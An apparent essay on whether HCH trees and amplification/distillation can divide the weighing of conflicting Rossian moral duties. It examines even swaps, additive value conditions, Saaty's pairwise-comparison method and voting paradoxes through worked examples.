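One reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that the flash of insight is less mysterious than the anecdote suggests. The condition on the houses is x² = n(n + 1)/2. Substituting y = 2n + 1 and z = 2x gives y² − 2z² = 1, a case of Pell's equation, which is usually solved with continued fractions. The solution in the required range is n = 288 and x = 204. An experienced mathematician could plausibly see the connection within a minute. Ramanujan's best-known remark, that 1729 is the smallest number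 expressible as a sum of two cubes in two different ways, wasn't spontaneous either. According to the mathematician Bruce Berndt, he had recorded it in a notebook before he came to Cambridge.

This makes Ramanujan's skill less mysterious, but a short-lived copy would still lack it, because the reply attributes such quick recognition to hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Another reply suggests that HCH would have to analyze the theorem-prover, work out why its methods succeed and then reason the same way, which could take an enormous amount of work. Christiano guessed that a tree with ten levels, ten questions per copy and a day for each copy might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers. He acknowledged that most people were less optimistic. The commenter cousin_it replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

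Harth uses the word "primitives" for operations that a mind performs in one step without any view of how they work. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in her head may think of 10 × 17, find 170, think of 2 × 17, find 34, and add the two. Each thought comes to her without her seeing how it was produced. The same is true of catching a ball, and of how Ramanujan came up with his continued fraction. Harth suggests that we use the word "intuition" when a primitive produces a result we can't explain afterwards, and he rejects the idea that intuition is a separate kind of thinking.

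If he is right, then the undivided weighing is not strange, since the copy who adds two subtotals also relies on a step that she can't look inside. But the people in a tree have to work with the primitives they already have, because acquiring new ones usually takes long experience. Harth notes that one can start with an expert, who has better primitives. For moral questions, this amounts to Gaut's advice to consult someone with more moral experience, except that copies of her would occupy every node in the tree.

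Choosing that expert is harder in ethics than in mathematics. People can trust Ramanujan's intuition without understanding how it worked, because they can check how often proofs confirmed his claims. A copy could even take "how often has this intuition been right?" as a subquestion. The woman's judgments about promises and injuries have no similar record. She can check whether her past verdicts were consistent and whether she still agrees with them, but a person with a stable bias would pass both tests.

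### What the trained model learns

If distillation used the woman's dilemmas, each training example would pair a description of a case with her verdict. The model would learn her weighing as a whole, along with everything else that influences her verdicts. It may learn that promises to sick friends bind her more strongly than promises to meet for coffee, and that she is easier on cyclists than on drivers because she cycles herself. Both patterns help predict her verdicts, and nothing in the training would indicate that she would defend the first but be embarrassed by the second.

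In the next round, she can ask the model which duty is weightier and get an immediate reply, so the infinite tower is no longer a problem. But the reply is a prediction of what she would have said, so at some point she has to weigh the duties herself. If she adopts the reply instead, her verdict becomes another training example, and her verdicts and the model's will go on matching. If she had done this in the first round, when the model's answers were still random, the model would have learned to repeat those random answers.

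Shah illustrates the intended progress with made-up levels of ability. A person starts at level 5, and the first model that imitates her reaches only level 4. With many copies of that model helping her, she reaches level 8, and the next model reaches level 7. Her knowledge of drugs or bus routes may well improve this way. But if the assistants don't improve her weighing of conflicting duties, it stays at level 5 in every round, and each new model learns a slightly worse version of it. Shah thinks a person would more likely stay at the top of the tree, but he allows that a model could replace her. The weighing would then start from level 4 and could get worse with each round of imitation.

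Even a faithful imitation might not be enough when the model takes on new work. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that each new system needs to be aligned on the new tasks it will perform and with the new powers it may have, and that even people are aligned with themselves only in some circumstances. The woman's verdicts about friends and cyclists show how she weighs a promise against an injury, but they are much weaker evidence of how she would weigh a peace treaty against a famine. She may have no settled view on that question for the model to learn.

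### Preserving a judgment and surpassing it

How much this matters depends on what the tree is for. If the aim is to preserve the woman's judgment while giving her better information, it is not a defect that she does the weighing herself, because her own sense of what a promise is worth is what the tree is meant to preserve. The Ramanujan case is not a problem for this aim either, since the tree doesn't need to have intuitions that she lacks.

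Dividing the weighing could put the woman's judgment at risk. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a critique of Christiano's approach by Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines a bureaucracy in which good people each handle small pieces of a problem and nobody understands the whole. Their goodness can't affect the result, because they can apply their values only to what they understand. Christiano answered that he doesn't assume that a system of aligned parts is aligned. He hopes to combine the parts without introducing harmful optimisation. But for the woman's dilemma, Yudkowsky's worry is a reason to keep the weighing undivided and leave it to someone who can see both the friend and the cyclist.

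She may not see them as clearly as she thinks. A copy who reports that the injury "isn't serious" has already made a small moral judgment without knowing that the alternative was to leave a friend alone with bad news. If the woman is to decide what counts as serious, the copies have to report the pain, the danger and the likely effect of a splint. This takes some discipline and gives her more to read in her fifteen minutes. Christiano acknowledges a similar tension, in that a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests. He isn't sure that even a prudent person can achieve both.

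If the aim is to surpass the woman's judgment, the undivided step is a much bigger problem. Yudkowsky describes a neural network that plays Go slightly better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Someone could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches, let it run from there, and repeat. The result would still not become arbitrarily good at Go, because there is no outside measure of whether its moves are improving. Christiano agrees that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He doesn't regard this as a strong objection, since he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions they face.

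That is easier to believe about the effects of a drug than about the weight of a promise. Two thoughtful people could reflect for years, agree on every fact about the hospital and the broken wrist, and still disagree about which duty is weightier. Each would have reached her considered judgment, but if Ross is right that there is a correct answer, at least one of them would be wrong.

A tree could still help a lot without improving how the duties are weighed. Suppose the woman gives the wrong verdict in thirty dilemmas out of a hundred, twenty because she lacks some fact and ten because she weighs the duties badly. Copies who found every missing fact would raise her from seventy right verdicts to ninety. To correct the other ten, they would have to split "which is weightier?" into smaller questions that she answers more reliably.

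## Rating duties in stages and cancelling equal reasons

The philosopher B. C. Postow devised a procedure for comparing prima facie duties within Ross's theory. Before judging which duty is weightier, the agent rates first how stringent duties of each kind are in general, then how stringent each duty is compared with others of its kind, and finally how specifically each duty demands the act it favours. Postow claimed that this would settle some conflicts but not all.

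### Three ratings for a promise

The coffee case is a natural test because Ross found it easy. The first rating favours the promise, since Ross thought that keeping promises normally comes before doing good. The second favours the cyclist, because a casual promise to meet for coffee is about as minor as a promise can be, while stopping dangerous bleeding is among the most important kinds of help. The two duties are about level on the third rating. A promise normally requires one particular act, here being at the café at four. Beneficence is usually less specific, because there are many people to help and many ways to help them, but the cyclist needs pressure on his wound now, and the woman is the only person there who knows first aid.

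Copies could do most of the rating. To rate the promise within its kind, a copy only has to compare it with other promises, so she needn't hear about the cyclist. The third rating depends largely on facts about who else could help and what else would suffice. The first rating can be made once and reused in every later dilemma, although philosophers disagree about whether there is anything to rate. McNaughton argued that Ross can't coherently claim that some kinds of duty are more binding than others without contradicting the rest of his theory. Robinson (2010) offers a reading of the claim that is both coherent and consistent with the theory.

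The woman must then reach a verdict from six ratings. Under one cautious rule, a duty wins if it rates at least as high as its rival in all three ways and higher in at least one. If neither duty wins, the rule gives no verdict. The three cases below illustrate the rule with invented ratings.

| Conflict | General stringency of the kind | Stringency within the kind | How specifically it demands the act | Result |
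|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee with a friend, or dangerous bleeding | Promise higher | Help higher | Level | No verdict |
| Solemn promise to be at the hospital, or a grazed knee | Promise higher | Promise higher | Promise higher | Keep the promise |
| Solemn promise to be at the hospital, or dangerous bleeding | Promise higher | Level, both near the top | Level | Keep the promise |

The rule gives the right answer about the grazed knee, which nobody doubted, but no answer in the case that Ross settled without hesitation. In the last case it is wrong, because a woman following it would leave a man to bleed to death. "Near the top of its kind" means something different for promises and for help. An ordinary promise may outweigh an ordinary favour, but saving a life, the most urgent kind of help, outweighs almost any promise. To correct the rule, she would have to compare the top of one scale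 with the top of the other, which is the weighing she was trying to divide into subquestions.

Under the rule, she would also go to the hospital when the cyclist has only a broken wrist. That may be the right answer, but she can rely on it only if she already knows that helping with a broken wrist matters less than keeping a solemn promise.

The third rating is more useful in Ross's case of the thousand units. Giving B 1,001 units does only one unit more good than keeping the promise to A, so beneficence hardly demands that act in particular. Keeping the promise would satisfy beneficence almost as well, whereas only the promised act satisfies fidelity. A copy could notice this without knowing how many units of good a promise is worth. Unless the promise is unusually slight, the ratings then give Ross's verdict that it should be kept.

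### Franklin's two columns

Benjamin Franklin's method weighs individual reasons without sorting them into kinds. He described it in a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who was deciding whether to take a new post, and called it "moral or prudential algebra". The course slides *Making Decisions* (Hilton, 2022) list the steps. You write the reasons for and against in two columns and spend a few days thinking of more. You then give each reason a weight and strike out any two on opposite sides that weigh the same. The reasons left over show which way to decide, unless something new occurs to you in the next few days. Franklin also struck out three reasons together when one seemed equal to two on the other side.

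The method suits long lists of reasons. Someone with six reasons to move closer to an elderly parent and six reasons to stay where she is may find four pairs that cancel, leaving two on each side. She never has to hold all twelve in mind, and a different copy could examine each pair.

But the pairs are rarely exactly equal. If each of the four reasons for moving slightly outweighed the one she struck out with it, the differences could add up to a good argument for moving that she would no longer see. Franklin's method also depends on finding reasons that balance. The woman with the friend in hospital has one reason in each column, so she can strike them out only if she has already decided that they are equally weighty. Otherwise, both columns stay as they were.

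### Making the options equal

More than two centuries later, Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa's *Even swaps* (1998) showed how to create the balance that Franklin had to look for. The decision maker imagines changing one option until it matches the other in some respect, then changes something else about it to compensate, so that the altered option is exactly as good as the original. Since the options no longer differ in the first respect, she can ignore it.

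In *Visualizing decision process on spheres based on the even swap concept*, Li and Ma (2008) trace the idea to Franklin's letter and retell the 1998 article's main example. A consultant has to choose between five offices, which differ in size, rent, services, commuting time and the share of his clients within an hour's drive. He can reject his current office immediately because another has the same floor space and is better in every other respect, a relation usually called dominance.

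He then makes the commuting times equal. He supposes that an office 20 minutes from his home is 25 minutes away and, to offset this, that it is within reach of 78% of his clients instead of 70%. He supposes that another office is 25 minutes away instead of 45, but that its rent is $150 a month higher. A third office now dominates this second one, so he rejects the second too. He deals with services and floor space in the same way, until one office remains.

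The method also works for duties if the agent can treat them as matters of degree. Suppose the woman was driving to the hospital and broke the mirror of a parked van when she pulled over to help the cyclist. If she stays until the ambulance comes, she can pay the van's owner when he returns. If she goes now, she will have to leave a note, and he will be paid in a week. She therefore has two options and three duties.

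| Duty | What she measures | Go to the hospital | Stay with the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Minutes the friend waits alone | 0 | 60 |
| Beneficence | Minutes the cyclist goes without help | 60 | 0 |
| Reparation | Days the van's owner waits for his money | 7 | 0 |

She starts with the mirror. She imagines that the owner has to wait seven days even if she stays, which makes staying slightly worse. She decides that cutting her friend's wait by five minutes would make up for that. Staying, with waits of 60, 0 and 0, is therefore as good as an imaginary option with waits of 55, 0 and 7. The owner now waits a week either way, so she can ignore his wait.

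Next she imagines that the cyclist also goes without help for an hour. She thinks that sparing her friend another 45 minutes would make up for this, which turns waits of 55, 0 and 7 minutes into 10, 60 and 7. Staying with the cyclist without helping him makes no sense as a plan, but the imagined option only has to be as good as staying and helping him. Going to the hospital means waits of 0, 60 and 7. The only difference now is that her friend waits ten minutes less if she goes to the hospital, so she should go.

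The same reasoning works for any number of duties. Each swap makes the options equal on one more duty, and the compensation always comes from a duty on which they still differ, so the duties already settled stay equal. With *k* duties, it takes at most *k* − 1 swaps to leave a single duty on which the options can differ, and the agent then chooses the option that is better on that duty. The agent can stop sooner if one option comes to dominate the other, or if the options were equal on some duty from the start.

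Suppose the woman thinks that even sparing her friend the whole wait wouldn't make up for leaving the cyclist without help for an hour. Bhattacharjya and Kephart prove in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps* that she can then make the swap the other way round, as long as the weights of her duties add up. She removes her friend's 55-minute wait and asks how long the cyclist would have to go without help to cancel the gain. Her answer must be less than an hour. If it is fifty minutes, staying is as good as waits of 0, 50 and 7 minutes, which is better than going to the hospital.

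### How far to trust the swaps

Hilton's slides advise people making a swap to concentrate on the definite amounts involved rather than on how important each objective seems overall. This counts against Postow's first rating. Ross thought that repairing a wrong normally comes before doing good, but the woman valued a week's delay in paying for a mirror at five minutes of her friend's time and an hour of first aid at forty-five minutes. Knowing how stringent reparation is in general helped her very little in judging this delay. The slides also point out that the value of a change depends on the starting point. Cutting five minutes from an hour's wait may matter less to the friend than cutting the last five minutes before the doctor comes in.

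The amounts don't have to be exact if one option is clearly better. The consultant pays an extra $100 a month in Li and Ma's version, and $200 in the slides, to raise one office's services from none to partial, but he chooses the same office either way. The woman's margin, however, is only ten minutes. If she had valued the cyclist's hour at 56 minutes of her friend's time instead of 45, she should have stayed.

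People's answers vary more than carelessness would explain. In an experiment reported in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) found that different sequences of swaps systematically led to different choices. They attribute this to small biases that accumulate from one swap to the next. These include scale compatibility, a tendency to give extra weight to the attribute in which the answer is measured, and loss aversion, which makes a loss count for more than an equal gain.

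The woman measured both her answers in minutes of her friend's waiting. If this made those minutes seem more important than they are, she asked for too few of them each time, and both errors favoured the hospital. Loss aversion would have made her ask for too many, since she was accepting losses for the cyclist and the van's owner in return for a gain for her friend. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel exactly. Another copy in the tree could measure everything in minutes of the cyclist's waiting. This would show whether the verdict depends on the unit, but if it does, the woman still has to decide which copy to believe.

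### When there are only two duties

Now suppose she never touched the van. She has two duties and needs only one swap. How much of her friend's hour alone would make up for an hour in which the cyclist gets no help? If the answer is less than the full hour, she should go to the hospital. If even the full hour isn't enough, she should stay.

But she already had to decide whether her friend's hour alone was worse than the cyclist's hour without help. The swap only restates this as a question of amount. It also requires her to find the balance point, when she only needs to know which side of it she is on to resolve the dilemma. She could narrow it down by asking whether thirty minutes would be enough, then forty-five, but eventually she might have to ask about sixty, which is the original dilemma.

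The amount can still be useful. If she settles on 45 minutes, she knows the decision isn't especially close. She can also reuse the figure if the ambulance will take twenty minutes instead of an hour, though she would have to consider whether the first twenty minutes are as bad for each person as the last twenty.

With three duties, even swaps replace one judgment about all of them with two judgments about pairs, which are easier to keep in mind but require more precise answers. The advantage is much greater with ten duties. But Ross's case of the promise and the accident involves only two duties, and each swap in a longer conflict requires the same kind of comparison. The abstract of *Even swaps* warns managers that "you'll still have to make hard choices" about values and trades.

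### When the weights can be added

When a copy answers the second swap in the van example, she compares the friend's wait with the cyclist's and doesn't know about the mirror. This is safe only if her answer would be the same whether the van's owner had to wait a day or a month. In general, the exchange rate between two duties, meaning how much fulfilment of one makes up for a given breach of the other, must not depend on how far the remaining duties are fulfilled. This condition is called independence.

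Even swaps can work without independence, as Bhattacharjya and Kephart point out, but the decision maker then has to keep every level in mind at every swap, because even those she has struck out can still matter. In a tree, this would mean sending the whole case to every copy, so the swaps can be separate subquestions only if independence holds.

It also bears on Olsen's idea that overall duty depends on a sum. To say that the weights of three duties add up is to say that we can score any option by

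V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃),

where x₁ is how far the option fulfils the first duty, v₁ turns that into a weight, and the better option always has the higher total. If two options are equal on the third duty, its term is the same in both totals and makes no difference to the comparison. Adding therefore requires independence. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, for three or more factors, the reverse is also true. If independence holds, such a sum exists, given some technical assumptions, mainly that the factors vary continuously and that very small changes in them never make a large difference.

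Ross's rule about virtue and pleasure violates the last assumption. If no amount of pleasure makes up for the slightest loss of virtue, then even the smallest change in virtue outweighs any change in pleasure, so the agent can't make an even swap in either direction.

Independence can fail in ordinary cases too. Ross held that pleasure is good unless it is undeserved or expresses a bad disposition. Suppose a woman has promised her sister to be home by nine, but her friend Tom is enjoying his party and will enjoy it more if she stays. Tom once cheated his business partner out of a large sum. If the partner has his money back, the woman might think that Tom's pleasure justifies being half an hour late. If Tom still has the money and is spending it on the party, she might think that his pleasure doesn't justify any delay. The rate at which she trades off fidelity against beneficence then depends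 on whether justice has been done.

If the partner won't get his money back whether the woman stays or leaves, justice seems to cancel out. A copy who then compares only the sister's wait with Tom's pleasure may answer "half an hour", when the right answer was "not a minute". The woman could fix this by counting only deserved pleasure as a benefit, or by treating the unfairness of Tom's enjoyment as a separate loss that grows with it. But someone first has to notice the connection between justice and Tom's pleasure, and a copy who sees only two duties at a time is poorly placed to notice it.

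With just two duties, there are no others for the exchange rate to depend on, so independence in this sense is automatic. The weights might still not add up. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out what else is needed, and the central condition is called double cancellation. Suppose the woman makes two judgments:

1. If the cyclist goes without help for 30 minutes and her friend doesn't wait, that is at least as bad as if the cyclist gets help at once and her friend waits 20 minutes.
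2. If the cyclist goes without help for 60 minutes and her friend waits 20, that is at least as bad as 30 minutes for the cyclist and 40 for her friend.

Write C for how bad a wait is for the cyclist and F for how bad it is for the friend. If the weights add up, the two judgments mean that

C(30) + F(0) ≥ C(0) + F(20),

C(60) + F(20) ≥ C(30) + F(40).

When we add these together, C(30) and F(20) appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is

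C(60) + F(0) ≥ C(0) + F(40).

She must therefore also think that an hour without help for the cyclist is at least as bad as a forty-minute wait for her friend. If she disagrees, no weights will reproduce all three judgments when added. Luce and Tukey showed that double cancellation, together with consistent rankings and some technical conditions, is enough to ensure that adding weights can reproduce the rankings.

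Copies could easily check for violations, since this takes only three verdicts and some arithmetic. A violation would show that either one of the verdicts is mistaken or the duties don't combine by addition, but not which. Experiments would be needed to find out whether people's actual moral judgments pass such tests. Judgments that pass could still be wrong, since a person with a stable bias could pass too.

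The conditions also allow many different scoring rules. Li and Ma's formula, which raises each rating to a power and multiplies the results, satisfies them because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The two rules for the thousand units also satisfy them, though one added 200 units for a promise and the other multiplied by 1.2. A woman whose judgments pass every test knows that some set of weights fits them, but she still has to supply the judgments.

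### Rewriting the duties

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed in 1990 that we can often resolve a conflict without weighing anything, by making one of the norms more specific. A norm such as "keep your promises" doesn't specify when, to whom or in what circumstances it applies, so the agent can fill in these details. The woman on her way to coffee might adopt "keep your promises to meet people, unless someone's life is in danger and you are the only one who can help". She can then treat the cyclist without violating any norm she accepts.

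The obvious reply is that she had to weigh the duties to know which exception to write. She could instead have written "unless someone is injured and you are the only one who can help". Under either version she should skip the coffee, but when her friend is in hospital and the cyclist has a broken wrist, she should go to her friend under the first version and stay with the cyclist under the second. To choose between the versions, she still has to decide whether a solemn promise outweighs an untreated fracture.

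Richardson's answer is that a good specification fits with the agent's other norms and helps to support them, so she doesn't have to choose by intuition. This gives the copies in a tree much more to examine than a bare verdict about one afternoon would. One copy could look for cases where the second version leads to absurd results, such as missing a funeral to help someone with a sprained ankle. Another could check it against what the woman believes about doctors who leave their families to answer emergency calls.

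The search can eliminate bad rewrites, and sometimes only one will be left. But calling a result absurd often means judging that one duty outweighs another, even if the judgment is easy, as with the funeral and the ankle. The woman may also find that two versions fit the rest of her beliefs equally well and differ only about her friend and the wrist, in which case coherence gives her no reason to prefer either.

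Rewriting has another problem, which Ross would have objected to. If the promise never covered emergencies, she breaks no promise when she leaves her friend alone in the waiting room, so it is hard to see why she should feel compunction or try to make it up to her friend. She could add another norm about apologising to people she has disappointed, but on Ross's view she wouldn't need one, because the promise still counted even though the cyclist's need outweighed it.

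## Comparing two at a time

Searching for a house is one example of how HCH could replace a long period of thought. The buyer is open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and cares about dozens of features, such as safety, price and whether she can walk to the shops. With enough time, she would look into every neighbourhood herself. With a tree of copies of herself, she can ask each copy about one feature of one neighbourhood. Another copy reads all the reports on that neighbourhood and judges it overall. Copies then compare the neighbourhoods two at a time in a knockout bracket, passing each winner up until one reaches the root.

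Suppose there are 300 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and 20 features. The copies at the bottom write 180,000 reports on 9,000 neighbourhoods. Every match eliminates one neighbourhood, so the bracket needs 8,999 matches. These fit into fourteen rounds because each round halves the field. No copy has to compare more than two neighbourhoods.

The bracket divides up the options, but each match still requires a full weighing. A copy who compares a safe, expensive neighbourhood with a cheap, lively one has to decide how much money the extra safety is worth, which is what made the buyer's choice hard. When there are only two options, the bracket has just one match, which is the original question.

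Comparing acts two at a time can still help with moral questions, because Ross's right act is the best of all those open to the agent, and the woman at the roadside has more than two. She could splint the cyclist's wrist and then leave, or send a bystander to sit with her friend. If she drops the worse act after each comparison, she can get through eight acts in seven comparisons, and one of them may be clearly better than both of the acts she started with. But if the last two acts are going to the hospital and staying with the cyclist, she still faces her original choice.

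A long bracket also gives the best option many chances to lose. If it has a 90% chance of winning each match, it survives fourteen rounds only 23% of the time. The buyer needn't worry much, because when the best neighbourhood loses, it will usually be to one that is nearly as good. But on Ross's view, the second-best act is wrong even if the match was close.

### The price of a promise

Copies can also compare amounts. Ross thought that 1,001 units of good for B didn't justify breaking a promise worth 1,000 units to A, and that only a much greater disparity would. Suppose that 10,000 units clearly would. The threshold then lies between 1,001 and 10,000, and the agent can approximate it by asking a copy about the midpoint, discarding the half of the range that the answer rules out, and repeating. The answers below are invented.

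| Benefit to B | Enough to justify breaking the promise? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | Yes | 1,001 to 5,500 |
| 3,250 | Yes | 1,001 to 3,250 |
| 2,125 | Yes | 1,001 to 2,125 |
| 1,563 | No | 1,563 to 2,125 |
| 1,844 | Yes | 1,563 to 1,844 |
| 1,704 | No | 1,704 to 1,844 |
| 1,774 | Yes | 1,704 to 1,774 |

Seven comparisons narrow a range of about 9,000 units to 70, and seven more would narrow it to about half a unit.

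The early comparisons are easy because 5,500 units is so much more than 1,000. But the questions get harder as the search approaches the threshold, whereas in the starred sum they got simpler at every level. If B would get 5,500 units in the agent's actual case, the agent can answer directly without the search. If B would get 1,750, the search helps only if the agent makes a comparison as difficult as the original one.

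The final range also looks more precise than it is. Someone who can't tell whether 1,600 or 1,900 units would be enough is more or less guessing in the last few rows, and people's answers to such questions can change with the wording. An early mistake is worse, because the search never returns to the part of the range it has discarded. If she had wrongly answered "No" at 2,125, she would have answered "Yes" four times in a row and ended with a threshold between 2,125 and about 2,195. A run of identical answers like this is a good reason to ask a fresh copy the question at the edge of the range.

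The search is more useful if its result carries over to other cases. A threshold of about 1,740 gives an exchange rate between fidelity and beneficence, but it fits both a rule that adds 740 units to the value of a promise and a rule that multiplies that value by 1.74. A second search, with a promise worth 10 units, could test them, since the threshold would be 750 under the first rule and about 17 under the second. If the threshold turned out to be 60, neither rule would be right, and the exchange rate would depend on the size of the promise in some more complicated way.

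The agent could also run this search in advance for many kinds of promise. With three levels for each of the features Ross mentioned (how explicit, recent and valuable a promise is), there are 27 kinds. Asking seven questions about each kind takes 189 questions, which is a small number for a tree. The agent could then estimate a new promise's weight from the nearest entries in the resulting table, so much of the weighing would be done before a dilemma arose.

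She would still have to judge which entries resemble her case. Suppose she made a solemn and recent promise only because the other person lied to her. The table has no row for lies, so someone has to notice that it needs one. The exchange rate must also satisfy independence, meaning it doesn't change with what the agent owes anyone else. Nobody can measure 1,000 units of good at a roadside, so the woman would have to search using minutes of waiting or degrees of injury, and each new measure would need its own table.

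### Twenty-one ratios

Another approach is to compare the duties themselves. Ross's seven duties form 21 pairs, and a tree could give each pair to a different copy. But six comparisons can be enough if each copy says how many times weightier one duty is than the other. For example, if beneficence has twice the weight of fidelity, and fidelity has three times the weight of reparation, then beneficence has six times the weight of reparation. If the judgments are consistent, six ratios that link all seven duties determine the other fifteen in the same way.

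Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method from the 1970s, uses ratios like these. The decision maker compares her criteria in pairs on a scale from 1, for equal importance, to 9, for extreme importance. She then compares the options in pairs under each criterion, and the method calculates an overall score for each option. Saaty (1990), in *How to make a decision*, suggests that choosing the factors is perhaps the most creative task in making a decision, but for duties, Ross has already chosen them.

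Suppose one copy judges beneficence twice as weighty as fidelity, another judges fidelity three times as weighty as reparation, and a third judges beneficence four times as weighty as reparation. We can write these answers as a matrix in which each entry is the weight of the row's duty divided by the weight of the column's duty.

| | Beneficence | Fidelity | Reparation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
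| Beneficence | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.558 |
| Fidelity | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.320 |
| Reparation | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.122 |

In *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, Saaty takes the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector, which is a list of weights that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. With three duties, a shortcut is to multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide each result by the total of all three so that the weights add up to 1. The cube roots here are 2, 1.145 and 0.437, which give the weights in the table.

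The answers aren't quite consistent, because the first two imply a ratio of 6 and the third copy said 4. The largest eigenvalue, λ, is the factor by which the matrix enlarges the list of weights, and it measures the mismatch. Saaty proved that λ equals the number of duties, n, exactly when the judgments are consistent. Otherwise it is larger. Here it is 3.018, so the consistency index is

CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1) = 0.018 / 2 ≈ 0.009.

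To interpret this number, *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) follows Saaty in dividing it by the average index of randomly filled matrices, which is about 0.52 for three duties. The resulting consistency ratio is about 0.02, well below Saaty's limit of 0.1.

The limit is rather loose. The third copy answered 4, but the matrix would have passed with any answer from 3 to 9, even though the weight of beneficence would have ranged from 0.53 to 0.64. An answer of 2 would have made the matrix fail.

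Copies who work separately have no way to keep their answers consistent. *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* (2026) notes that independent comparisons needn't fit together as a whole, and according to *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025), real matrices are usually inconsistent. Asking fewer questions hides the problem. Six linked ratios between seven duties can never contradict each other, however carelessly they were judged, because only the other fifteen comparisons could expose a mistake. When only some comparisons are missing, the usual method fills the gaps with the values that make the others look most consistent, so *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) warns that the ordinary limit on inconsistency would accept too many inconsistent matrices.

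### An extra act that changes the verdict

The woman who broke the van's mirror now rates her two acts under each duty. Going to the hospital is six times better than staying as far as fidelity is concerned. Staying is three times better for beneficence and twice as good for reparation. The method turns these ratios into shares, so going gets 6/7 of the score for fidelity, 1/4 for beneficence and 1/3 for reparation. Multiplying each share by the weight of the duty gives

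going: 0.558 × 1/4 + 0.320 × 6/7 + 0.122 × 1/3 ≈ 0.45,

staying: 0.558 × 3/4 + 0.320 × 1/7 + 0.122 × 2/3 ≈ 0.55.

She should stay. But suppose a copy points out that she could stay by sitting on the kerb or by kneeling on the pavement, and that these are equally good in every respect. The scores are now divided among three acts. With going listed first, the proportions are 6 : 1 : 1 for fidelity, 1 : 3 : 3 for beneficence and 1 : 2 : 2 for reparation. Going gets about 0.344 and each way of staying about 0.328, so now she should go to the hospital.

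This is called a rank reversal. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear drew attention to it in 1983 with an example in which adding a duplicate of the leading option put a different option in first place. Defenders of the method reply that a new option can sometimes give a person a good reason to think again. The option of asking the friend's sister to go to the hospital would give such a reason, but the option of kneeling hardly would. In a tree, the copy who lists the acts could change the verdict by listing them in more detail.

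We can avoid this kind of reversal by raising each rating to the power of the duty's weight and multiplying the results, as in Li and Ma's formula. With the weights fixed, the order of two acts then depends only on the ratios between their ratings. Going scores about 0.88 times as much as staying, whether or not kneeling is also considered.

A deeper problem is that it is unclear what it means for beneficence to be twice as weighty as fidelity when nobody has specified the promise or how much help is at stake. If the copies answer in general terms, they are rating kinds of duty, as in Postow's first stage, but Ross thought that a duty's stringency varies with the situation. If they answer about this friend and this cyclist, each ratio requires fully weighing two duties in the case at hand. With two duties there is only one ratio, and any copy that can supply it has already resolved the dilemma.

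### An experiment with six principles

In *The four principles*, Page (2012) tested whether general weights of this kind predict people's verdicts. She gave 94 first-year psychology students in Queensland six principles of medical ethics: non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy, justice, confidentiality and truth-telling. For each of the fifteen pairs, the students chose between two general statements, such as "One has a moral obligation to help other people", and rated how strongly they preferred the one they chose. Page calculated each student's weights by Saaty's method.

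Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, at 0.25, and truth-telling had the lowest, at 0.12. The other four averaged 0.15 or 0.16. Individual weights varied widely. One student gave non-maleficence 0.48, while another gave it 0.07 and confidentiality 0.47.

The students' answers were also much less consistent than Saaty recommends, with an average consistency ratio of 0.32. For example, in one matrix that Page prints, a student rated autonomy three times as important as justice, and justice three times as important as non-maleficence. Those ratings would make autonomy nine times as important as non-maleficence, but the student rated the two equal when comparing them directly. Page points out that such answers needn't be careless, since people may judge the principles on more than one dimension. The average weights hardly changed when she left out the most inconsistent students.

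The students had also read four cases, including one about a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses and one about a patient who wanted to end their life. They rated how ethical the action in each case was and whether they would do the same. Page found no significant correlation between any of the six weights and any of these ratings. Among the 24 correlations with ratings of how ethical the action was, the strongest was −0.17.

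This fits Ross's view that stringency depends on the situation, and Page suggests that the details of a case may "re-weight" the principles. But the result is weaker than it looks, because with 94 people a correlation must reach about 0.2 to count as significant, and the study could easily have missed a smaller one. Page also notes that the weights didn't vary much. And a student who cares strongly about preventing harm could support or oppose helping a patient to die, depending on what she counts as the harm. The experiment gives the woman little reason to trust general weights in her own dilemma, though it doesn't prove that they are useless.

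Saaty tested his scale on examples where he already knew the right answer, but nobody can test it that way on the weight of a promise. The consistency ratio is a poor substitute for such a test because judgments with a stable bias can still be consistent.

### When copies only rank the acts

Giving ratios is demanding, so each copy could instead take one duty and just rank the acts by how well they fulfil it. Suppose the woman with the broken mirror can go to the hospital at once, take the cyclist to a private clinic on the way, or wait by the van for its owner and splint the cyclist's wrist in the meantime.

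| Duty | Hospital | Clinic | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 1st: she arrives on time | 2nd: she arrives half an hour late | 3rd: she arrives too late |
| Beneficence | 3rd: the cyclist gets no help | 1st: a doctor treats him | 2nd: he gets a splint |
| Reparation | 2nd: she pays in a week | 3rd: the clinic's bill delays payment for a month | 1st: she pays today |

She could compare the acts in pairs and prefer whichever one more duties favour. Fidelity and reparation favour the hospital over the clinic, fidelity and beneficence favour the clinic over the van, and beneficence and reparation favour the van over the hospital. Each act therefore loses to another by two duties to one. This is Condorcet's paradox of voting, with duties in place of voters.

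If she runs a bracket on these votes, the order of the matches decides the winner, so a copy who only drew up the bracket would have chosen the act. If the first match is the hospital against the clinic, the hospital wins it and then loses to the van. If the clinic is matched against the van first, the hospital wins overall, and if the van is matched against the hospital first, the clinic does.

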